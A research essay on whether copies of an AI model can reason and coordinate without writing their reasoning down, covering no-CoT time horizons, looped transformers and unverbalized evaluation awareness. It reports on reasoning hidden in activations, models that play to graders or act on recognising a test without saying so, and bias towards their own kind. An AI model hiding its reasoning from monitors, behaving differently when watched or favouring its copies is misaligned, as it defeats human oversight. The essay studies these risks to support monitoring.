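They also used DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some questions test understanding and have a right answer, such as whether a woman about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should first buy a sleep mask so that she can't see what is in them. Others ask for the model's attitude, such as whether exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. On 24 of the 130 attitude questions in the Kimi study, the model's answer changed from one that only evidential decision theory supports to one that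 only causal decision theory supports. On two, it changed the other way.

It is less clear how deep the change went. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. Afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where many users favour cooperating with copies, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, the trained model still said no all 20 times. In its chains of thought, Kimi reasoned its way to the view that the forum was mostly right. The researchers think it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They expect any such pressure from more general training with several agents to be weaker and noisier, though there may be far more of it.

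Without such training, the trend is away from causal decision theory. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that a June 2025 test found every model taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Its own check of models from early 2026 found that they take one box and also smoke in the smoking lesion case, a combination that fits Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. When asked in the Kimi study which theory they prefer, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

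Epoch AI scores models on the 407 DTBench questions that have right answers. Guessing gets 40%, and the highest achievable score is close to 100%. Models that do better on such questions tend to lean more towards evidential decision theory on the attitude questions. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this pattern, and Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

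Cooper counted 17 questions on which even Opus 4.7 did not always give the evidential answer. On 13 of these, functional decision theory also recommends the evidential answer. She set aside another 16 questions because they also measure other things. In one of those, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more like a causal reasoner, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered no, which counts as the causal answer, but a model could answer no without favouring either theory.

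### Expecting cooperation and predicting it

Even if models increasingly favour cooperating with agents that reason as they do, Tim Chan thinks they need more than a willingness to cooperate in order to coordinate. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studied how well models predict each other when they can't communicate. Commenting on another researcher's results, Chan accepted that superrational reasoning seems to help some recent models avoid defecting against identical copies. But he argued that cooperation between different models also depends on other abilities, possibly quite advanced ones. A model that simply expects others to reason as it does can be exploited by those that don't, and he saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

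Kundu and colleagues' results support Chan on this point. They showed models each other's answers and reasoning on several sets of test questions and asked how similar the two were. The models gave high similarity scores on every set, even Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which their answers differed greatly. When the players received similarity scores based on the actual answers to that exam, they almost always defected. When they received the models' own judgments instead, they cooperated much more and earned an average of about 1.6 points each, compared with 1.0. The shared overestimate helped them as a group, but a model that cooperates because of it gets nothing against GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every similarity score and gets 3 points in that case.

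This is less of a problem for exact copies, because whatever inclines one to cooperate also inclines the other. They can still misjudge how often they make the same choice. Claude Haiku cooperated about 70% of the time when told the similarity was 80%. Two instances choosing independently at that rate would match only 58% of the time.

Kimi's first answer at the fair contained a similar mistake, the claim that two instances given the same sheet would produce the same output. Kimi was then trained with a method that has an effect only when answers to the same prompt differ, so its instances must have given different answers to at least some of the 32 prompts.

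## How much can a model work out without writing anything?

Kimi's reasoning repeated the argument about the other vendor many times, but only a few lines determined its answer. A model could do equivalent reasoning without writing it down if the steps fit into the computation between one written token and the next. How many steps fit depends on the network's depth and how well the model learned to use that depth in training.

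### The depth limit

When a model with 100 layers reads a prompt of 5,000 tokens, it processes all 5,000 positions, but information only moves up through the layers. Any result therefore reaches the top after 100 layers, whatever route it takes through the prompt. A longer prompt lets the network do more work in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps where each depends on the result of the one before.

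After writing a token, the model runs through its layers again from the first. If the same model writes 1,000 tokens, its longest possible chain is 1,000 × 100, or 100,000 layers. But each token carries little information, because it is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 entries. To get a complicated result back to the first layer, the model has to spell it out over several tokens.

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues based much of their case for reading models' reasoning on this limit. They proposed an "externalized reasoning property" with two parts. For sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it contains. The first part follows from the architecture. The second depends on models learning from human text to use words roughly as people do, and limited depth wouldn't prevent a model from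 using ordinary words in a private code.

The property requires only some of the reasoning on a hard task to appear in the text, so a model could write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part in its activations. Korbak and colleagues also left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They expected the property to cover fewer tasks as models became able to do more reasoning in their activations, and they gave no numerical threshold for "sufficiently difficult".

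### Putting a number on it

Researchers have tried to supply that number with the no-CoT time horizon. They collect tasks, estimate how long each would take a person, and make the model answer at once. Then they fit a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^a),

where a controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

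*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's Astra, using 37 benchmarks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*. The 31 with single-token answers are the better test of unwritten reasoning, because on the other six the model writes a longer answer, such as a program, and could use it as working memory. The researchers told Astra to respond from "immediate recall" and to make its answer the first token. They checked that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens.

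*Think Fast* put the horizon of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, at 3.0 minutes. The paper's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models' horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, the follow-up put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

Astra's scores rose most on tasks that need several dependent steps, though a few puzzles of that kind remained hard.

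| Answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups, up to ten hops | 63% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne false-belief questions | 59% | 99% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 pattern puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 pattern puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

In a chained lookup, the model needs each answer to know where to look next, so a ten-hop question has nine intermediate answers that the model never writes down. The Sally-Anne questions are named after a test for young children in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The child has to keep what Sally believes separate from what is true, and a copy has to do the same when another copy has seen a different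 prompt.

The comparison between the two models is slightly uneven. Astra had a new system prompt that the researchers had found helped elicit immediate answers, and it got one attempt at each question, while GPT-5.5 got eight. These differences are unlikely to explain a jump from 44% to 100%.

### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

The figure of 15 to 40 minutes depends partly on tasks that nobody ran. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and a benchmark that a model nearly always passes can't show where it begins to fail. Astra also failed many short puzzles, such as KenKen and sudoku. Because it did almost perfectly on some longer tasks and poorly on some shorter ones, the fitted curve was almost flat. For the 31 single-token benchmarks, the curve crossed 50% at 2.5 hours, and the data gave no useful upper limit.

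The researchers thought it implausible that Astra could do very long tasks this way, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and gave Astra zero on each. The estimate dropped to 18.7 minutes, with a 95% interval of about 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's performance barely varied, the estimate was 9.2 minutes.

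One reader asked what evidence justified the zeros, since the original data didn't imply them. The researchers answered that Astra already fails at some short tasks, so a fuller set of benchmarks would surely include long ones that it can't do. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many such benchmarks to add, and the estimate depends on that number. With three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate is 43 minutes. Across all the combinations they tried, it ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

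The lower end of the interval varies much less. It stays between about 6 and 11 minutes in every combination, and is 13 minutes with no imaginary benchmarks. So the data support "at least several minutes" better than any figure in the middle of the range. GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes is also uncertain, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour, so the ratio between the two models is less certain than their scores on individual tasks suggest.

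The UK AI Security Institute's tests are a check that doesn't depend on imaginary benchmarks, though they cover only mathematics. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found in December that Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models it had tested before was about 6 minutes. Astra's horizon on the competition mathematics in the September study was around 24 minutes, which is roughly comparable.

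Astra is still unreliable on many tasks shorter than its 19-minute horizon. In the fit that gives 18.7 minutes, a is about 0.55, so the chance of success rises to 80% only for tasks of about a minute and a half. The same curve gives Astra roughly a one in four chance on a task that takes a person two hours. The 50% horizon is therefore much too short for judging whether a model could *occasionally* reason its way to a decision unseen, and much too long for judging whether it could do so dependably.

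### Counting to 300

A model can also do better on some problems when it gets extra tokens that contain nothing useful. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 fairly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots, lorem ipsum text and repeating the problem five times worked about as well as the numbers.

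Filler tokens help because the network computes something at every position. While it processes filler such as "147", it can also work on the problem, and the final position can use that work. Because the filler is fixed in advance, it can't carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom, so the model can do more work in parallel but can't do a longer chain of sequential steps.

Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024. Greenblatt found the first measurable gain in Claude 3 Opus, and describes the ability as a very basic kind of metacognition, since the model has to use otherwise idle positions. But the problems involved a lot of arithmetic, and he couldn't rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic. Some models gained nothing. Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic problems fell from 53% to 32% with filler, though repeating the problem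 raised it to 68%.

Astra gains more from filler than Opus 4.5 did. In the September study, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. The gain on graduate-level science questions was under 4 points. On one test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten filler numbers lowered the score by 14 points. The chained lookups and Sally-Anne questions couldn't show an effect because Astra was already at or near 100%.

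A coding agent's prompt may contain thousands of tokens of files and logs, and positions that have little to do with a given question might serve the same purpose as deliberately added filler. These experiments don't test that, but they make it unsafe to assume that all the computation relevant to a decision happens at the token where the model outputs it.

### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth, unlike filler, raises the depth limit. Models with recurrent depth are also called looped transformers, because they feed the output of a block of layers back into the same block. For example, a network might have 10 layers, then a block of 20 that runs four times, then another 10. It stores the weights of only 40 layers, but information passes through 10 + 4 × 20 + 10 = 100 layers.

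Looping weakens the depth argument because a result from the top of the block can return to its first layer without becoming text. Korbak and colleagues' argument depended on results being able to return to earlier layers only through the chain of thought. They warned that models built to reason in their activations might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts. Developers still have a commercial reason to build such models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

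The claim that Astra is such a model rests on press reports. The Information, a technology publication, reported around the start of September 2026 that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the network. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "confused reporting" and said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This statement limits how deep Astra can be but doesn't describe its design. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored Korbak and colleagues' paper. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

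Doubling the number of layers could much more than double the no-CoT time horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) reports from experiments on open-weight models that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the horizon. If that held generally, twice the layers would give about six times the horizon, because 1.3 to the power 2.6 is about 2, and 2 to the power 2.6 is about 6. Astra's horizon of 18.7 minutes is also about six times GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes, but the match is weak evidence. The experiments had several confounders, running the same weights again probably helps less than adding new layers, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5.

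Researchers also disagree about how much hidden depth should cause concern. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a model still relies mainly on text as long as no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses readable words. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model could loop through a network of that depth 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, thinks this kind of limit provides less assurance than it seems to. Circuit complexity experts he consulted told him that a limit on depth achieves much only if it is very low, and he calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". In his view, ordinary transformers may already be deep enough for a good deal of hidden reasoning, and the benchmark results fit that view better than they fit Roger's threshold.

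Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, defends Astra on related grounds. Looping adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress the written reasoning. A larger ordinary model would have much the same effect. The difference is that a developer may be able to add more loops without training a new network. Greenblatt worried that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now.

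Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, is some precedent for such a dial. It trained with an average of 32 loops and could make use of 64. But according to a literature summary that Claude Fable wrote for *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, larger looped models have used fewer loops, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, the largest so far. Some small models became unstable in training with as few as three to six loops. So nobody has shown that hundreds of loops would be practical in a frontier model. The post's guess for Astra is three or four.

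### Better prediction, less writing

Models would probably get better at working things out without writing even if their architecture stayed the same. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that as pretraining improves, OpenAI's models become much smarter even when they use no verbalized reasoning. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text.

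The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI's November 2026 study of what affects monitorability found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It also links reinforcement learning and model-generated data to models having greater control over what they write, which is a separate threat to monitoring.

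It makes sense that better prediction would have this effect, because a page of mathematics often states a problem and then gives the answer without the working. To predict the answer, the network has to compute it within a forward pass, or within the passes over whatever text comes between. Pretraining therefore rewards the network for fitting more computation into the depth it has. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, by contrast, lets it write as many intermediate steps as are useful.

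draganover collects evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT ability of the finished models, and argues that every leading developer should publish the relationship. A correlation of this kind can't show how much comes from better use of the same layers. Models with lower perplexity are often larger as well, and may have more layers. For predicting what the next model can do unwritten, though, it may not matter much which of the two is responsible.

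OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 base models on a set of its own code kept out of training. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If no-CoT ability follows perplexity, forecasts based on the earlier years will be too low, as the *Think Fast* forecast already seems to be.

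Developers can't easily give up better pretraining to keep models writing out their reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. A developer could cap a model's loop count without losing much, but worse pretraining would make the model worse at nearly everything. According to Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, the model shows a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models.

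### Minutes are not steps

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Human time is a poor guide to how many dependent steps a network needs, so a 20-minute horizon doesn't mean that the model thinks silently for 20 minutes.

Someone who spends 20 minutes on a competition problem uses much of that time to read it, remember a useful theorem, try one approach after another and multiply numbers by hand. A network may recall the theorem in a few layers and explore several approaches in parallel. Only work that has to happen in sequence uses up its depth. This also helps explain why a model can fail at a problem that takes a person little time. In a KenKen puzzle, a player fills a grid with numbers that must satisfy several arithmetic conditions at once. The puzzle requires little recall, but much of the work has to happen in order because each number limits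 what can go in the other cells.

Astra's horizons on single benchmarks range from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting misbehaviour from an agent's actions alone. The September study gives meaningful horizons for 16 benchmarks, and they are typically a few minutes. Those 16 exclude the benchmarks that Astra has nearly solved, so they understate the improvement, but they also show that the pooled figure of 15 to 40 minutes doesn't describe a typical task.

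Even a task that looks strictly sequential may have a shortcut. Suppose the prompt lists where every item in a chain of lookups leads. A network could follow the links one at a time, which takes ten rounds for ten hops. Or it could work out where two hops lead from every item at once, then use those results to find where four hops lead, and then eight. Combining eight hops with two gives the answer after four rounds. Astra's perfect score therefore shows that it can get the result of ten dependent steps without writing, but not that it performs ten steps one after another.

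The human times are rough estimates. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, a selective American mathematics contest. An average adult would need far longer, if they could solve the problems at all, so using average adults as the reference would lengthen the horizon even if the model stayed the same.

A horizon describes a single answer, so it also doesn't limit the total amount of unwritten work in a long task. An agent that works for several hours writes thousands of tokens, and the network can do some hidden computation for each one. But to carry unwritten reasoning back to the first layer, an ordinary transformer has to put something into its text or actions, which could be as small as a choice between two equally natural words.

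Tests of particular operations are therefore better evidence about copy reasoning than the horizon is. Chained lookups test whether a model can carry one unwritten result into the next step, and Sally-Anne questions test whether it can keep track of what somebody else knows. Without writing, GPT-5.5 often failed at both, while Astra almost never fails at either.

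## Do models act on knowledge about themselves without saying so?

Tests of unwritten reasoning, such as chained lookups, use prompts that contain both the facts and a question about them. Reasoning about copies instead starts from facts about the model itself, such as which model it is and how it tends to make decisions, and nobody asks about those in ordinary work. For monitoring, the most important case is a model that uses such facts without mentioning them in its chain of thought. Most of the evidence involves facts unrelated to copies.

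### Predicting one's own answers

To guess what its copies will do, a model needs some idea of what it would do in their place. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have this knowledge. For example, a model had to give the second character of what it would write if asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

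Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. It might only have learned patterns from those examples, so Binder and colleagues also trained models on examples of each other's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's answers only 31.8% of the time. Llama was also worse than GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o's answers. Each model seems to have had information about itself that wasn't in the examples.

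Some of this information is about how much a model's answers vary. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On a similar task, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predictions and the real frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 points, even though the training examples included only the most likely answers. Copies need such estimates to judge how often their answers will match.

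The models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be positive. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain the failures, because a model can't simulate a whole story in one forward pass. The same limit could affect copies. A reasoning model often chooses after a thousand or more tokens of reasoning, and it can't silently run through all of that to predict what another instance will choose. It has a better chance when the choice needs little reasoning.

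Better self-prediction also did not help GPT-4o coordinate. On a test of matching answers with copies of itself, it scored −0.05 before the self-prediction training and 0 afterwards, which Binder and colleagues still count as low. These models are from 2024, and newer ones can do more reasoning steps without writing them down.

Models can also describe habits they learned only from examples. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as always choosing the riskier option, without any description of it. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. If training made a model tend to favour its copies, a developer might therefore find out by asking it, provided it answered honestly.

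### Why a correct prediction may play no part in the choice

All these results show that a model *has* knowledge about itself. Suppose the coding model on the shared server correctly predicts that it would leave half the processors free for a copy. It may get this answer by working out what it would choose and reporting the result, in which case the report doesn't explain the choice.

In another experiment consistent with this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved, but gave it no examples of predicting its new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time. Changing the model's behaviour had therefore changed its predictions about itself. To show that a model uses its self-knowledge, an experiment would have to change what the model believes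 about itself and find that its behaviour changes as a result.

Asking a model about copies also draws its attention to them, which may not happen when it is busy with somebody's tests, and often gives it time to reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the model, reports that models agreed more with evidential decision theory when they could put more effort into reasoning. The advice a model gives about copies after thinking it over may therefore differ from what it does in the middle of another task.

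The model may also recognise the question. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 recognised a decision problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled which answer they defend, and wrote that this was the expected answer. Anthropic notes that awareness of being tested may have influenced the model's choice.

### Noticing a planted thought

A model could also know something about its current internal state, which neither its training data nor its prompt describes. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) using concept injection. The experimenter finds the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adds it to the network's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that this may happen and asks whether it notices anything.

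*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. When Opus 4.1 succeeded, it reported an injected thought before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey warns that some details in its reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishment.

Other researchers have since found the effect in open-weight models, where they can inspect the probabilities behind each answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an injection shifted these probabilities even when the models denied it in their answers. In all three models tested, the signal was weaker in the final layers than in earlier ones. So a model can register something without reporting it when asked.

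Researchers disagree about what the model detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* discusses work by Lederman and Mahowald, who investigated whether the injection merely makes the preceding text look improbable, so that the model infers that something is wrong without access to its own activations. *Latent Introspection* cites evidence that models can't reliably tell an injection from a comparable change to the input, which also suggests that they detect anomalies in general. But a little extra training raised the detection rate to as much as 95.5% with no false alarms, so the 20% figure may understate what models could learn to do.

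These experiments show that models sometimes have information about their own states and sometimes don't report it. But only the answer to a question about the injected thought depended on it, so the experiments don't show a model using that information to decide something else. This is an important limitation for copy reasoning.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the closest parallel researchers have measured. Being tested, like the presence of a copy, is a fact about the model's situation that the prompt often doesn't state, and it can give the model a reason to behave differently.

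Models' written remarks about being tested are a poor guide to what they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

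Someone who read only the chains of thought would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. The first row also needs careful interpretation, because asking whether something was a test can create a suspicion that wasn't there before.

Activations provide evidence from the original run. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. They built a probe that scores how test-like an activation is, using the differences in activations within 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model was talking to a real user in one prompt and an AI evaluator in the other. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user's message more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of test awareness. Prompts with more test-like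 activations were hardly more likely to make a model mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer.

A probe could be detecting the style of benchmark questions even if the model hasn't concluded anything. Anthropic therefore also uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into short descriptions. jeibros reports in *claude knows when youre testing it* that NLAs found unverbalized test awareness in under 1% of real conversations with Claude and in 16% to 26% of safety tests. The signal fell when researchers rewrote the tests to sound more like real users.

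Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos 5's safety audits using probes, NLAs and ratings the model gave when asked afterwards. All three methods found high rates of test awareness, but they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed it. Anthropic says the measurements may be noisy or flawed, or each may capture a different aspect of test awareness. It also cautions against treating NLA descriptions as reliable accounts of what a model is thinking.

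### What happens when researchers suppress it

Researchers test whether models *use* this awareness by subtracting the corresponding pattern from the activations and observing the effect, a method called steering. The results vary from model to model.

The largest of these effects was in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on a misalignment test rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted a test-awareness pattern, according to *balancing rigor and utility*, a review of interpretability research. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing test awareness in that model led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly going along with misuse and harmful instructions. *Evaluation Awareness* describes similar results for Claude Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic reports generally limited changes for Mythos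 5.

These experiments are evidence that models use their awareness of being tested, but a model that misbehaves more under steering wasn't necessarily behaving well because it thought it was being tested. A contrived request is a sign of both a test and an attempt to trick the model. Anthropic suggests that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Steering can also fail to suppress the awareness itself. thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced what it wrote about being tested but had much less effect on its unverbalized awareness, at least by some measures.

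Donnelly and colleagues cite equally mixed results from other methods. In one study, adding thoughts about being tested to models' chains of thought, or removing them, changed how often the models took covert actions. In another, similar edits had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. A third found that models trained on information about how tests work may behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

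OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra committed 53% fewer serious violations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also mentioned being tested on more of the tasks (9.6%, compared with 2.8% for Sol). When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Written suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unwritten suspicion might, because this check relied on the chain of thought and would have missed it.

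### Two cases of unverbalized use

Anthropic's study of "grader awareness" comes closest to showing a deployed model acting on something it doesn't write. While training Mythos 5 on coding tasks, Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that the model was representing how its work would be graded. Anthropic often found these signs in environments where a model could earn more reward by pleasing the grader, and they became more common as training went on. A monitor reading the chains of thought flagged far fewer episodes.

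Anthropic then steered against this awareness. It built the steering pattern by comparing activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with activations on versions that added that the code would be graded. After steering, Mythos 5 less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. The awareness therefore contributed to these habits, and because the model seldom mentioned it in its chains of thought, much of that influence was probably unwritten. But the effects were mostly superficial. Anthropic found no serious increase in misaligned behaviour, and the code stayed much the same.

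Donnelly and colleagues produced a clearer case by training Qwen3.5-27B to behave this way. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign, §, to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They told the model that it belonged to this family and trained it not to mention the sign, or any suspicion that it was being tested, in its chain of thought.

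On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers, but only 17% of its chains of thought mentioned that the question looked like a test. When the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation, the model added the sign to 0.1% of its answers. On a set of harmful requests, it added the sign to 5.0% of its answers by default and 94.3% when the prompt said that this was an evaluation, and it still hardly ever discussed being tested.

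This meets the standard for use, since the researchers changed one fact and the model's behaviour changed with it. It also shows that a model can act on a belief about its situation without mentioning that belief in its chain of thought. However, the researchers had deliberately removed reasoning that revealed the belief from the training examples, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens by itself.

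Even when an NLA description seems to reveal a model's belief, it doesn't show how that belief affects behaviour. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had come to depend heavily on the model. The model behaved well, repeatedly directing the user to friends and a therapist, while NLAs described the exchange as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned one. In other transcripts, an early version of the model apparently represented its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Because the same unwritten belief went with both good and bad behaviour, a monitor that detected it still couldn't have predicted what the model would do.

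### Why copies may be different

Training gives a model many opportunities to learn about tests, because reinforcement learning consists largely of graded tasks. A model that anticipates the grader can earn more reward. Anthropic saw much less grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff's ordinary work, which suggests the model had learned to recognise the settings where anticipating the grader helps.

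Few training tasks reward a model for noticing a copy of itself. Usually one instance does the work, and its reward doesn't depend on whether another party has the same weights. The Kimi experiment is an exception, and there the training taught the model to defect. A copy is also harder to spot than a test. A multiple-choice question looks like a test, but a message from a copy can look like one from any capable assistant unless the prompt says which model wrote it.

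Awareness learned in one setting may not carry over to another, either. Donnelly and colleagues' model added its sign to nearly every exam answer, but on two sets of tool-use tasks it did so only 6.3% and 0.4% of the time, even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. Copies are most likely to meet in tool-use tasks. But developers increasingly have models start and direct other instances of themselves, and if training rewards a model for predicting what those instances will do, that training will supply the cues that are now scarce.

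One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model treats its own kind differently. Claude grades transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user, and is told that the author was either Claude or another company's model. The transcripts are the same in both conditions, so any difference in the scores comes from what Claude believes about the author. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10, the first clear bias of this kind since Opus 4.7. The grader isn't asked to take the author into account, so this is a small instance of a model using such a fact unasked. It may not involve any reasoning about copies, because a grader can favour its own kind without predicting what another instance would do.

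## Can copies coordinate when nothing is written?

Copies can arrive at matching or mutually helpful behaviour in at least four ways, and only some involve reasoning about copies. For example, Claude is slightly lenient towards transcripts it believes are its own, which would lead two copies to treat each other more kindly without either predicting what the other will do.

### Four routes to the same choice

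Take the two instances on the shared server again. Both leave half the processors free, and neither transcript mentions the other job.

Each instance may have done the whole inference in its activations, going through the steps of copy reasoning before writing its next token. This *silent inference* is reasoning about logical correlation in the full sense, because the choice would change if the correlation were weaker.

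Alternatively, the presence of a copy may have triggered a *learned rule*, such as "leave room for copies of yourself". In that case, any reasoning about logical correlation behind the choice happened during training or in the text the model trained on, rather than when the model chose.

With a *shared bias*, the instances agree because they have the same habits or the same favourite among equal options. Their decisions are logically correlated, but neither reasons about the correlation.

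*Carried-over reasoning* was written down somewhere other than the transcript of the instance that acts on it. An earlier instance may have worked through the argument and left the advice "use half the processors" in a shared notes file, or in the summary an agent passes on when its conversation grows too long. This counts as reasoning about logical correlation, but the acting instance's transcript may contain only the conclusion.

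The boundaries between carried-over reasoning, learned rules and inference aren't sharp. If a developer trains a new model on transcripts that contain the argument, carried-over reasoning turns into a learned rule. A rule that gives the right answer in enough different cases becomes hard to distinguish from inference.

### Why agreement proves so little

Suppose a model has to choose one of four file names and, for no strategic reason, picks them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Two copies that choose independently both pick the first name with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both pick any given one of the others with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They agree 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 52% of the time. Copies that picked uniformly at random would agree 25% of the time, so someone comparing the two figures might mistakenly think the first pair had found a way to coordinate.

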